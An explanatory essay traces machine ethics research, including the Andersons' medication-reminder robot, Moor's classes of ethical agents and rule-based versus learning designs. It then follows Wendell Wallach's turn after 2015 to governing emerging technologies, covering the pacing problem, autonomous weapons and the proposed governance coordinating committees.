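# Machine ethicists' shift from building moral machines to governing emerging technology after 2015

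## What did machine ethicists set out to build?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computers and robots take moral considerations into account when they choose actions. Researchers also called it machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. A small group of philosophers and computer scientists founded the field in the 2000s. Around 2015, one of the best known of them, Wendell Wallach of Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, shifted his main focus from designing moral machines to governance, the question of how societies should steer AI and other fast-developing technologies.

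The older field of computer ethics dealt with what people do with their computers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) wanted to extend it to what the machines themselves do. Anderson and Anderson, in their edited collection *Machine Ethics*, made the same distinction between ethics for machines and ethics for the people who use them. Colin Allen was a philosopher of cognitive science at Indiana University, and Iva Smit was a consultant on decision-making systems. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, did some of the field's earliest experiments. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, contributed a classification of ethical machines.

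*Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) describes machine ethicists' aim as designing artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. Such a machine was usually called an artificial moral agent. None of them thought a robot needed a conscience in the human sense. Moor compared this to a chess computer, which plays good chess without being conscious.

They started early because of an engineering problem. Hundreds of people in different companies write the parts of a large system, so often nobody can predict what the whole system will do in a new situation. Allen and colleagues dismissed stories of robots enslaving humanity, but they concluded that systems acting on their own in varied settings would need "ethical subroutines", a phrase they took from *Star Trek*.

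One domestic case illustrates much of the work. A robot in an assisted-living home brings a resident his tablets, and he refuses them. The Andersons built a first version of this robot on Nao, a small humanoid from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and described it in *Robot Be Good* in Scientific American. After the refusal, the robot must choose whether to ask again, let the matter drop, or tell a doctor. Three duties bear on this choice: securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing the harm of missing it, and respecting the decision of a competent adult. A robot that reminds too often, or reports the refusal too soon, violates the third. The robot must also choose between delivering the tablets and recharging its battery.

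### Autonomy and sensitivity

Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) contains a chart, developed with Smit, that plots any tool by its autonomy and sensitivity. Autonomy is how far the tool acts without a person directing it. Sensitivity, at its far end, means sensitivity to moral considerations. Wallach went through the chart in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019). A hammer scores zero on both axes. A thermostat scores a little on both, since it registers the temperature and switches the heating by itself. Further out on the chart, curved lines mark off three regions.

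In operational morality, the designers can foresee nearly every situation the machine will face, and they program its responses in advance. A care robot might ask the patient at ten, ask again at half past, and e-mail the nurse at eleven. Any consideration it shows for the patient comes from the programmer or the programmer's employer.

Functional morality begins when a machine meets a situation its designers did not foresee and needs its own procedure for assessing the moral side of it. In another interview, the Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), Wallach used the self-driving car as an example. The care robot would soon meet such situations too, such as when a patient refuses his tablets because yesterday's made him sick, or because his daughter is visiting and he doesn't want her to see them.

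Full moral agency goes beyond that, and so far only humans have it. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* classifies agents slightly differently. "Ethical impact agents" merely have effects that matter morally, like a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. "Implicit" ethical agents have safety built into their design, like a cash machine that limits withdrawals. "Explicit" ones identify and process ethical information and work out what to do, and "full" ones also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Implicit and explicit agents correspond roughly to operational and functional morality. Moor thought explicit agents were the right goal, because full agents might never exist and merely implicit ones were not enough.

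The Andersons' robot belongs somewhere near the line between operational and functional morality. It weighs the duties itself, using a principle that isn't specific to any one patient. But it can only remind, wait or notify, and it meets so few kinds of situation that a programmer with enough time could have written out the answers by hand. A robot that moved around the whole home and took requests from everyone would rank higher on both autonomy and ethical sensitivity.

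The worrying part of the chart is where autonomy is high and sensitivity is low, and machines were already there. Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a certain credit card until he had nearly reached the Pacific. The card company's computer flagged his account because of a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, and he had to phone a person before he could buy petrol. Wallach and Allen expected worse than this kind of nuisance. *Moral Machines*, a review of their book in Philosophy Now, quotes their prediction that within a few years a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophic incident.

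### Rules, learning and mixtures of the two

A top-down design for a moral machine starts from an ethical theory or a set of rules, which the machine then applies. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot must not harm a human or allow harm through inaction, must obey humans, and must protect itself, with each law yielding to those before it. These laws handle the case of the refused tablets badly. If missing a dose does any harm, the first law overrides the patient's order to go away, so his refusal carries no weight in the cases where it matters. The laws also require the robot to understand a good deal about its situation. Wallach told the Carnegie Council that a robot on a battlefield might not know whether a surgeon with a knife was treating a soldier or killing him.

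Utilitarianism, which tells the agent to produce the greatest total benefit, seems better suited to a computer, but an action's consequences have no obvious end. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach pointed out that a machine would need a great deal of information about the world and human psychology before it could calculate the total benefit. He and Allen judged top-down theories unworkable for real-time decisions.

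That may have been too hasty. The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews responded by citing a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. They began with judgments that people in many populations share about trolley cases, puzzles in which saving five people from a runaway train means that one other person dies. They found that the judgments fit a single principle, double effect, which holds that using harm as a means is worse than foreseeing it as a side effect. They then wrote the principle as a working, top-down logic program whose reasons a human can read. The program lacks breadth, though a care robot may not need much.

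In a bottom-up design, the machine gets no explicit rules. Either it learns by trial and error, with rewards for good behaviour, rather as a child does, or its designers let many variants compete and keep the best. But it is hard to say what counts as best. A care robot rewarded for every tablet a patient swallows may well learn to pester the patient. Allen and colleagues added that upbringing does not produce moral humans very reliably, so a similar process might not work reliably for machines. In 2009 Wallach also thought that the learning algorithms of the day fell far short of what very young children can do.

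Hybrid designs combine the two approaches, and the Andersons' robot is a small example. Its duties come from the top down, from a standard list in medical ethics. Each is a *prima facie* duty, which binds unless a stronger one overrides it, but the list doesn't rank the duties by strength. The Andersons filled that gap from the bottom up, with examples of correct judgments. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007), an article that predates the collection of the same name, showed that a machine could extract a principle from such examples in a limited domain. In the case they used, a patient refuses treatment, and the options are to accept the refusal or try again. The Andersons wrote each option as a row of whole numbers from −2 to +2, one per duty, with positive numbers for duties the option satisfies and negative numbers for duties it violates.

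This gave 18 possible cases in which one option is better than the other. The program learned from four of them, with the ethicists' verdicts as right answers and the same four cases with the options reversed as wrong answers. It started from the hypothesis that every action is better than every other, then added conditions until the hypothesis covered the right answers and excluded the wrong ones. Each condition sets a minimum difference between the two options on some duty. The resulting principle gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases. The robot used a version under which it should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting that decision would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote his welfare. The result is neat, but the test was easy because it involved three duties, two options and experts who already agreed.

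A physician first enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could do, the hours until that harm occurs, and the same two figures for the lost benefit. The robot adjusts its duty scores as time passes. The scores would hardly change for a vitamin pill, so the robot would accept the patient's refusal. If missing a drug would be dangerous by evening, the scores would rise until the principle required another reminder, and then an e-mail to the physician. People therefore still identify most of what matters morally. The physician judges how bad a missed dose would be, and the Andersons assumed that the patient was competent.

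The battery problem involves more duties. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) scored six actions against seven duties at a moment when, judging by the scores, a reminder was due. Three duties score zero for every action. The scores for the other four are below, with a plain sum added for comparison.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy | Sum |
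|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot gives the reminder. Adding up the scores would not have singled out that action, since charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1. The principle has to rank keeping a commitment above having a full battery and above being generally helpful. If nothing were due and the battery were low, the robot would recharge under the same ranking.

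Hybrids add the difficulty of getting their parts to work together. Wallach expected a moral machine to need rules, learning and what he called supra-rational faculties, such as emotions, social skill and perhaps consciousness. A robot that could tell a considered refusal from a frightened one would need at least some of these faculties. Nobody had a design for combining all these parts. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen attributed many of the limitations to ignorance about what makes humans moral agents, a subject with many theories and no consensus. The 2006 article had already proposed that, if there proved to be clear limits on building or managing moral machines, attention should turn from reliance on autonomous systems to more human intervention.

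### Friendly AI

Another group was working on what sounded like the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "friendly AI" for the task of making a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) safe for humanity. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that Yudkowsky's side presumed very high intelligence and asked how to tame it, while the machine ethicists began with the simple systems they had and expected capabilities to grow in steps. A machine ethicist asks whether the care robot should remind the patient a second time, while a friendly-AI researcher asks what a vastly more intelligent successor would do with the goal of keeping him healthy.

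Some machine ethicists doubted that the second question would ever come up. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) was openly sceptical of a coming leap to superhuman intelligence. Wallach was less dismissive. He argued in 2009 that if future machines might want to override their restraints, moral propensities should be built into the foundations of complex systems, not added on. Research on friendly AI contributed to what people now call value alignment. Its practitioners and the machine ethicists barely knew of each other until 2015.

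### Governance, law and timing

A care robot's design is only one way to settle what it may do. A nursing home can also restrict its use, an insurer can decline to cover it, and a parliament can pass a statute. Governance includes all of these, while government is only the state's part. Wallach's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the report of a workshop series at The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, counted machine ethics among the instruments of governance, along with regulation, standards and industry's own rules. On that view, moving from moral machines to governance means using more instruments while keeping machine ethics as one of them.

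Hard law consists of legislation, regulation and treaties, which public authorities can enforce. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, a company that mishandled a robot's record of who took which tablets could face a fine. Soft law consists of standards, codes of conduct, certification and similar measures that set expectations but that governments do not directly enforce. Under the Robot Exclusion Protocol of 1994, for example, a website posts a file listing the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Programs written to follow the protocol avoid those pages, but the file does not block other programs.

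The pacing problem, in which technology develops faster than law and ethical oversight, is one of two timing problems that make the choice between hard and soft law difficult. In the Carnegie Council interview, Wallach gave the example of lethal autonomous weapons, which militaries were moving towards before meaningful human control over them had been secured. He complained that legislators who try to catch up are told that they do not understand the technology and will damage innovation.

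Faster legislation would help with the pacing problem but would do less about the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book. A technology is easiest to control early, when nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, it is so entrenched that it is very hard to change. Wallach's example was social media, which had become part of daily life before people saw how others could use it to undermine democracy. The same could happen with care robots. A regulator looking at the first few would have little evidence to go on, and one who waited twenty years for good evidence might find that care homes no longer employed night nurses.

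## Why did Wendell Wallach turn to governance?

Wallach's turn to governance took about six years. After *Moral Machines* (2009), he began a much broader book on emerging technologies, which are fast-developing fields with uncertain effects on society, such as AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and geoengineering. By May 2013 he was presenting a plan for a new kind of oversight body, and the book, *A Dangerous Master*, came out in June 2015. His main reason at the time was the pacing problem. In 2015 he still listed moral machines among the things engineers should explore, and he didn't say that they had failed.

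### From computer consulting to machine ethics

Wallach came to the subject late and from outside the universities. He told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that he liked astronomy and genomics as a young man, but that the civil rights and anti-war movements drew him into social science. He spent part of the 1970s as a spiritual mentor, then started and ran two computer companies in the early years of the personal computer. He eventually handed both to their employees so he could write books.

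Once he was writing, he realised that he had fallen behind on cognitive science. This led indirectly to an invitation to the first meeting of a technology and ethics working group at Yale. He told the Future of Life Institute that Nick Bostrom and Bonnie Kaplan had started the group. Bostrom, a philosopher, later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence, and Kaplan worked on computing in medicine. Bostrom left after about a year. A year later Kaplan had an accident, and Wallach chaired the group for the next eleven years.

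The group met inside a bioethics centre but dealt with technology in general. Wallach remembered struggling in those years to think broadly and still find a topic narrow enough to study. He found one after a conference in Baden-Baden, where he met Colin Allen. The two began to work on machine morality with Iva Smit, who had started the workshop there but dropped out of the project before the book appeared. Machine ethics therefore narrowed Wallach's general interest in technology, and *A Dangerous Master* looks partly like a return to that broader interest.

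### The argument of *A Dangerous Master*

The book's title comes from Christian Lous Lange, a Norwegian peace activist of the 1920s, who called technology a good servant but a dangerous master. Wallach meant the book as a primer for general readers. Much of it covers individual technologies, including engineered organisms, the human genome, life extension and cyborgs, and what could go wrong with each. In his launch talk, published by the Carnegie Council as *A Dangerous Master* (2015), he predicted that crises and personal tragedies made possible by new technologies would "increase dramatically over the next 20 years". He hoped people would prove him wrong by acting on the prediction.

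Part of Wallach's case was that complex adaptive systems can behave unpredictably and, under pressure, tip suddenly into a different form. These systems, such as organisms and financial markets, have many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings. Some fail because of wrongdoing or incompetence, as in the Gulf oil spill, and some because of bad design, as at Chernobyl. Others have what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which nobody does anything wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, three components failed at the same time. The engineers had planned for each failure but not for all three together, and checking every such combination would have been an endless job.

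The same unpredictability had led Allen, Wallach and Smit to want machines with some moral judgment of their own. In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach concluded instead that somebody has to watch the whole system, because a care robot with excellent judgment can still be one of three components that fail together. This is why he was interested in resilience engineering, the design of systems that can absorb a failure and recover, and why he advised decoupling critical infrastructure from systems that are too complex.

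Wallach's other main argument was that innovation was accelerating and oversight was falling further behind, although he granted that this pacing problem had always existed. He called the outpouring of discoveries and tools a "techstorm", comparing it to incessant rain, which is destructive even though showers are good for flowers. He drew a parallel with the Industrial Revolution, whose benefits arrived only after a period of child labour, unsafe factories and misery for much of the workforce. His argument didn't depend on a coming superintelligence, about which he called himself a "friendly skeptic".

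Wallach rejected the Collingridge dilemma, which seems to rule out any remedy, as too simple. He argued that every technology passes through inflection points, when a small change can lead to a very different outcome. He gave two examples. Health authorities prepared for a pandemic when bird flu and swine flu appeared. In 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent human genes, at a time when people believed that patents already covered 44 percent of them.

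These examples are weaker than they look, because flu is a very old danger and the court acted after years of patenting. They show that people can sometimes intervene in time, but not how to recognise the right moment in a field nobody yet understands.

Wallach wanted to keep the adoption of technology to a "humanly manageable pace". Eleonore Pauwels, in *Surviving the Techstorm*, her review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, explained this as a pace that still allows individuals, institutions and governments to make informed decisions. The Ars Technica review stressed that he wanted to curb the blind adoption of scientific results, not scientific inquiry itself. Wallach accepted that precautionary rules can delay beneficial research and put a country at a competitive disadvantage, and he told the launch audience that technological development can stagnate as well as overheat.

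Most of the remedies in *A Dangerous Master* come in the last four of its fifteen chapters, including one called "Engineering for Responsibility", judging by the contents list on the bookseller Better Read's page for the reissue. At the launch, Wallach proposed that engineers treat responsibility as part of a system's specification. They could settle in advance who would answer for a failure, just as they already check that a component won't overheat. He also wanted ethicists on design teams and suggested that any future nanomachine contain a part that a known chemical could dissolve. He mentioned moral machines as one more thing to explore.

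The next chapter, "Tools for Governance", is only about twelve pages long, which is short for a book that marks its author's turn to governance. It describes a governance coordinating committee that would monitor one technology, look for gaps in its oversight and bring together the people who could fill them.

### What reviewers accepted and disputed

Reviewers generally liked Wallach's questions more than his answers. Although Adam Thierer had written a book in favour of letting innovators proceed without permission, he called *A Dangerous Master* by far the most thoughtful of the recent books critical of technology in Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016). He shared the book's preference for soft law, but thought Wallach had offered little evidence for his claim that the accelerating pace of technological change makes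 people's lives worse.

Ronald Bailey's review in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Riding the Techstorm*, was much more hostile. He pointed out that people in modern societies live longer and healthier lives than their ancestors did because inventors took risks. That is a good reply to the claim that fast change has been bad for people so far. It is a weaker reply to Wallach's prediction, which was largely about rare failures in tightly connected systems, because average lifespans would give no warning of such a failure.

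Bailey's best example was the ozone layer. Wallach had conceded that nobody could have foreseen the damage from the propellants in spray cans, and Bailey replied that no committee would therefore have blocked them. (Bailey named hydrofluorocarbons, but the damage came from chlorofluorocarbons, which hydrofluorocarbons later replaced.) Governments banned the chemicals by treaty after scientists identified the harm, and Bailey counted this as a success for trial and error. But chemists published their warning in 1974, and governments didn't agree on the treaty until 1987. A body that only monitored the science and pressed people to act on it could have been useful in those thirteen years.

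Bailey also described the committees as gatekeepers that would give or refuse permission. Wallach gave them no such power and wanted them to avoid regulation where they could, but he encouraged this misreading by writing that they would "oversee the industries" in each field.

Thierer's other objection, that Wallach never gave a test for when a technology needs hard law and when soft law is enough, is harder to answer. Thierer does offer a test, which reserves precaution for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. But it requires a kind of evidence that, if Collingridge was right, tends to arrive when a new technology has already become difficult to control.

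The friendlier reviewers also had doubts. Pauwels agreed with most of *A Dangerous Master* but found "a whiff of science fiction" in it. She also called Wallach's view of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, "unduly Manichean". The Ars Technica reviewer thought some of the technologies were so remote that debating them seemed almost silly, but largely came to accept Wallach's view that this is the best time to do it. Publishers Weekly admired the analysis but dismissed the end of the book as an "obligatory how-to-fix-it conclusion".

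Wallach later found faults in the book himself. In the preface to the reissue of *A Dangerous Master* (Wallach, 2024), he admitted that clean energy had become cheaper much faster than he had predicted, and that he had not fully covered the rise of digital wealth and the power of "tech titans". He had also seen no clear evidence of a major crisis from the release of a genetically modified organism. He had anticipated a pandemic, without giving a date, but when one came, emerging technologies mainly contributed a vaccine. Wallach wrote that countless people would have died waiting for vaccines made by traditional methods. This is some evidence against slowing technological development, or at least against doing so without a way to tell which technologies to slow. His main prediction covers the period up to 2035.

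Wallach wanted the book's readers to feel able to join the debate, but he said in 2021 that many had given up after a few chapters because he had frightened them.

### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons are machines that can choose a target and attack it without a person directly in control. Machine ethicists disagreed about whether to address the problem these weapons posed through machine ethics or through governance.

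Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, claimed that he could program a robot to follow the laws of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and that it would then behave more responsibly than human soldiers. He cited research from the US Surgeon General's Office in which most soldiers would not report a comrade even for an atrocity. Wallach told his launch audience that Arkin was "being a little naïve". Nobody knew how to make a robot tell combatants from noncombatants, so he thought such robots would be usable only in very tightly constrained circumstances. He admitted that soldiers also struggle when a fighter dresses as a villager, but thought they had an awareness that engineers could not yet build into a machine.

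Others wanted to ban autonomous weapons. Two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the physicist Jürgen Altmann. A wider coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in April 2013. Wallach considered himself part of the campaign but doubted its plan for an arms control treaty. He pointed out that the difference between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one may be a few lines of code, or a switch that someone installs after the inspectors have left.

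Wallach preferred to begin with a moral principle, that machines must not make decisions that result in human deaths. He wanted human rights bodies to treat breaches of it as *malum in se*, a Roman term for something evil in itself. He cited slavery as a precedent, because people had accepted it for thousands of years before they came to see it as evil in itself. He also said he had called for a US presidential order declaring that lethal autonomous robots violate existing humanitarian law before the campaign began. If he remembered the order of events correctly, he was making governance proposals by early 2013 at the latest.

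Wallach objected that killer robots would make mistakes, but according to the Ars Technica review, he also thought them evil in themselves because nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. Better programming does not answer this second objection. Even if Arkin's robot followed the laws of war perfectly, it would still be unclear who was responsible for the deaths. Wallach also feared that autonomous systems in general would undermine the principle that a person or company is responsible for the harm a technology causes.

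### How far back the turn goes

Wallach helped propose the committee two years before the book. He and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who specialises in the governance of new technologies, presented *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* at a conference in Phoenix on 21 May 2013 (Marchant and Wallach, 2013). Their slides already describe a committee that would coordinate stakeholders, flag gaps and avoid regulation where possible. They published a book chapter on it the same year.

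Wallach was still adding to the plan in 2015. The programme for the third conference in the series, ASU College of Law's *Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2015), lists him as moderator of a robotics session that May. His abstract for the conference, *A Comprehensive Set of Approaches to Maintain Control of Emerging Technologies*, sets out nine elements of a full response, including acting at inflection points, monitoring major technological thresholds, coordinating stakeholders, engaging the public and putting flexible oversight in place. Another element is building social values into the design of new technologies, but none of the nine is specifically about moral machines.

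2015 is a reasonable date for the turn only because the book made it visible to a wide public. Wallach has played down the turn. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer described him as moving from bioethics to machine ethics to AI governance, he answered that he had worked on all three from the start and that only the emphasis had changed.

The history of the Yale group supports Wallach's claim that his interests were broad, but there is less early evidence of an interest in governance. In their 2006 article, Wallach, Allen and Smit called for more human intervention only as a fallback, which was far from a plan for a new institution.

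### Why the emphasis changed

Wallach said in 2019 that he started the book because he had noticed, after *Moral Machines*, that very few people understood the whole range of emerging technologies, and that specialists in one field often knew little about the others. At the launch, he had similarly told the audience that few of them would know what all these sciences were about. In the Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), he also recalled being among the first to notice that these technologies would radically alter human history, and wanting the public to join debates that were too important to leave to policymakers and inventors. His claim to have been early is hindsight, but he had already said in 2015 that he wanted people to join the conversation.

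Wallach wrote a primer because he wanted to cover more technologies. That aim also partly explains the move to governance, though he didn't put it this way. Machine ethics is a method for computers and robots. Nobody can program a synthetic microbe or a cloud of particles in the stratosphere to make moral decisions, so anyone who wants to deal with all these technologies together has to look at the people and institutions around them.

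The pacing problem is the explanation best supported by sources from the time. It was central to the book and the launch talk, and the emphasis on being nimble and adaptive in the design Marchant and Wallach presented in 2013 makes most sense as a response to it. In 2019 Wallach recalled that the proposal began over coffee, when he and Marchant, after years of complaining about how hard it was to govern new technologies, asked each other what they would propose if they had some influence. The recollection is late, but it fits the earlier documents. It also suggests that Marchant, who already worked on law and governance, had considerable influence on Wallach's direction.

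Slow progress in machine ethics may well have made other work more attractive to Wallach, but the evidence for this is weak. When asked in 2019 for examples of working systems, he replied that "there really isn't much" and said that researchers were still struggling with low-level problems. But he did not offer this as his reason for leaving the field, and in the same interview he called machine ethics "the name of the game".

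New audiences probably did more to keep Wallach in governance than to bring him there. He first heard of value alignment at a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, well after the committee proposal. Career incentives are also unlikely to explain why he started, since he said in 2021 that the ethics of emerging technologies had offered few if any rewards for most of two decades. The organisers of the World Economic Forum's meetings in Davos asked him to open discussions on subjects as varied as food security and the law of the ocean, and he would take a few minutes there to outline the committee. People told him it was a great idea and that somebody should do it, and by 2019 he was organising an international congress to get something like it started.

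## How would a governance coordinating committee work?

In 2013, Marchant and Wallach proposed a governance coordinating committee (GCC) that would find gaps in the oversight of a single technology and get others to fill them. It would have no power to issue licenses, bans or fines. In the abstract of their talk that year, they called the committee an "issue manager" and suggested trying it out on robotics or synthetic biology. They made their case at more length in "Coordinating Technology Governance" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, summer 2015), where they called it a "governance coordination committee".

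### Too many bodies

Marchant and Wallach saw the weak oversight of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, more as a problem of too many governance efforts than too few. In the United States in the 2000s, federal agencies coordinated much of their work through the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, ran a Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. An International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON) held meetings on safety, as did university centres funded by the National Science Foundation. The chemical company DuPont wrote a risk framework with Environmental Defense, an American environmental group. Three standards bodies also opened discussions. By 2015 there were over a dozen significant voluntary schemes for nanotechnology.

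Marchant and Wallach granted that the variety was partly a strength, since anyone can start a voluntary scheme without waiting for a federal agency. But they thought the separate efforts never reached the critical mass needed to make a real difference. This is plausible, though they didn't name a hazard that went unaddressed because two of these groups hadn't talked to each other.

Better support for a coordinating committee comes from how many others had reached similar conclusions about nanotechnology or other fields. A presidential bioethics commission wanted a coordinating body for synthetic biology. The law professor Ryan Calo proposed a federal robotics commission. Daniel Fiorino, who had spent much of his career at the Environmental Protection Agency, suggested a "Nano Stewardship Council" to offer a neutral forum and collect information.

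Older technologies needed less coordination. One agency and a definite group of companies could deal with asbestos at work, or with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Drones, in contrast, raise questions of air safety, privacy and policing, and different people are responsible for each. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, listed biased algorithms and technological unemployment among the AI risks outside any existing agency's jurisdiction.

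### Monitoring, managing and modulating

The slides that Marchant and Wallach showed in 2013 sort the committee's work under three verbs: monitor, manage and modulate.

To monitor a technology, the staff would collect every significant law, standard, code and proposal for governing it, then compare them to find gaps, overlaps and contradictions. With drones, they might notice that the Federal Aviation Administration's rules left out surveillance, and ask companies, legislators and advocacy groups how to oversee it and who should pay. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, described this monitoring as an early warning system for problems that no existing programme covers. They also suggested that the committee rate how well other bodies' programmes meet their stated goals. These ratings could be very useful, because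 organisations can easily announce a voluntary programme and then neglect it, but they could also antagonise organisations whose help the committee needs.

The committee would also act as a clearinghouse, gathering studies of the technology and its social effects in one public place. It would not produce new data, though it might commission a review if it had the money. In its reports, it would explain to the public which harms were close and which depended on discoveries not yet made. Journalists who received an alarming press release could call the committee to ask which kind of harm it described.

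The committee would manage mostly by getting people to talk. It would run an open forum for all the organisations with a stake in the technology, sometimes hundreds of them, and try to narrow their differences without expecting them to agree. For a specific problem, it could invite the few parties who mattered most and help them negotiate a joint programme. According to the slides, the staff would have to show each party why cooperation was in its own interest. Legislators tend to put off new rules until they are forced to act, and then respond to the last disaster. Regulators worry about being blamed for new harms, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) worry that nobody will listen to them.

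Modulating a technology means adjusting the pace of its development. To speed it up, the committee could coordinate research funding, encourage shared test methods, or bring companies together to clear a patent "thicket", a mass of overlapping patents that blocks new products. Marchant and Wallach offered much less on how to slow a technology down. They wrote that society would sometimes need to deal with problems before products went on sale, but didn't explain how the committee would hold the products back. Presumably it would have to persuade people. The omission is odd, since Wallach's book argued for a slower pace.

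They also wanted a council where representatives of the different committees could compare results and look for problems that cut across technologies.

### Influence without authority

Marchant and Wallach insisted that the committee must not usurp the authority of regulatory agencies. Agencies would be unlikely to cooperate with a committee they saw as a rival. A new regulator would also face the slow procedures that had led Marchant and Wallach to look for an alternative.

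The committee would depend on its reputation as an honest broker. A company might listen to learn which uses of its product the public was likely to accept and what counted as responsible risk management. On their 2013 slide about influence, Marchant and Wallach wrote "carrot and stick" beside industry, and further down they listed funding and lower liability. The Issues in Science and Technology article describes how the committee could apply the stick. It could urge an industry to govern itself and point out that it would otherwise propose an alternative to the legislature, which was likely to be more bureaucratic and less adaptable than self-governance. Legislators would take such a proposal more seriously if they knew that the committee had looked for other remedies first.

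Marchant and Wallach admitted that a committee needs credibility to have influence, but needs some influence before anyone finds it credible. They hoped that respected people, such as retired leaders from industry, government, the military or universities, would break this circle by taking on a committee as a personal mission. Wallach calls these people "accomplished elders" in his book. In her review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Eleonore Pauwels remarked that he never specified their qualifications.

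### From technical fix to statute

The list of remedies the committee would try, in order, grew between 2015 and 2019. In 2015 Marchant and Wallach put soft law before hard law. In 2018 they added that the committee should consider engineering solutions and changes in social norms before either. In 2019 Wallach described four steps to the Future of Life Institute: feasible technical solutions, then corporate self-governance, then soft law, and finally hard law where enforcement is necessary. Soft law comes before hard law largely because it is easier to introduce, and easier to drop when the technology changes.

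Suppose a county starts using a neural network to set how many hours of home care each disabled resident gets. One woman's hours fall from thirty a week to eighteen, and neither her caseworker nor the company that sold the system can tell her why. Wallach and Marchant singled out this kind of opacity as a pressing problem because it may be impossible to establish what went wrong after an accident or other harm.

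The committee's staff would first find out whose job it is to deal with the problem. They might find that the health department inspects the carers and a privacy regulator checks how the county stores its data, but that nobody checks whether the county can give reasons for cutting someone's hours.

The staff would then look for a technical fix. Software might show which facts about the woman had lowered her hours. Or the neural network might be replaced by a points system that a caseworker can read and that sets the hours about as well. Wallach and Marchant warned that engineers often propose "fanciful gadgetry", so the staff would need to ask what a fix would cost and how soon it could be ready. If the points system worked, the committee could stop there.

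If it didn't, the company might agree to govern itself. It could set up an ethics review board, test each version for bias and have a person check every large cut in hours. But these promises would bind only that company, and a competitor that made none of them could offer the next county a lower price.

The committee could invite the vendors, several counties, disability groups and a standards body to agree on a standard and have outside inspectors certify each system. They could revise the standard in a year or two if better methods of explanation came along. The weakness is enforcement, since a vendor could ignore the standard and a county short of money could buy from that vendor anyway.

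The committee would then go to the legislature, where it might recommend a right to an explanation or a ban on opaque systems for decisions about care. Wallach and Marchant read the European Union's data protection law as giving people a right to an explanation of any decision made by an algorithm, and they thought the law was arguably too broad. Their committee would therefore probably recommend something narrower.

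Somebody other than the committee has to act at every step, and meanwhile the woman may be living on eighteen hours of care. Under Marchant and Wallach's proposal, the committee would turn to law once it had determined that other solutions were impossible or insufficient. It could presumably save time by making that judgement without waiting for each one to fail in practice. But Marchant and Wallach gave no standard for making the judgement, and a vendor could always ask for another year to let the voluntary scheme work.

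### Precedents

Marchant and Wallach considered the International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON) the closest precedent. It began in Houston in October 2004, and Rice University administered it. It ran forums on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology, kept an online database of published studies, and set up a wiki, the GoodNanoGuide, with advice on handling nanomaterials. Most of its money came from companies, which paid $50,000 a year for membership.

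The trouble over this money started before the first meeting. In *Nanotech Environmental Activist Shenanigans*, the investor Pearl Chin retold a Washington Post report that companies had given $500,000 and that none of the three environmental representatives ICON had invited would join. Jennifer Sass of the Natural Resources Defense Council thought that ICON's "heart is in the right place" but that its funders might have too much influence. Pat Mooney of the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation, objected that a council with members from Japan and France still left out two-thirds of the world. Chin had little patience with these objections. She argued that companies had to pay because they had to show customers that their products were safe, and she asked whether the activists had ever offered to raise money themselves. Tim Harper wrote in *Thanks, but No Thanks* that ICON should have involved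 the environmental groups from the beginning, and that inviting them after asking industry for donations was bound to make them suspicious.

There is less evidence that the money distorted ICON's work. In 2006 it funded and published a review of how companies handled nanomaterials. According to *ICON Report Finds Nanotech Policies Lacking* (2006), the researchers found that the industry needed to document and share its safety practices better. The criticism was fairly mild, but a body that existed only to reassure the public would probably not have published it.

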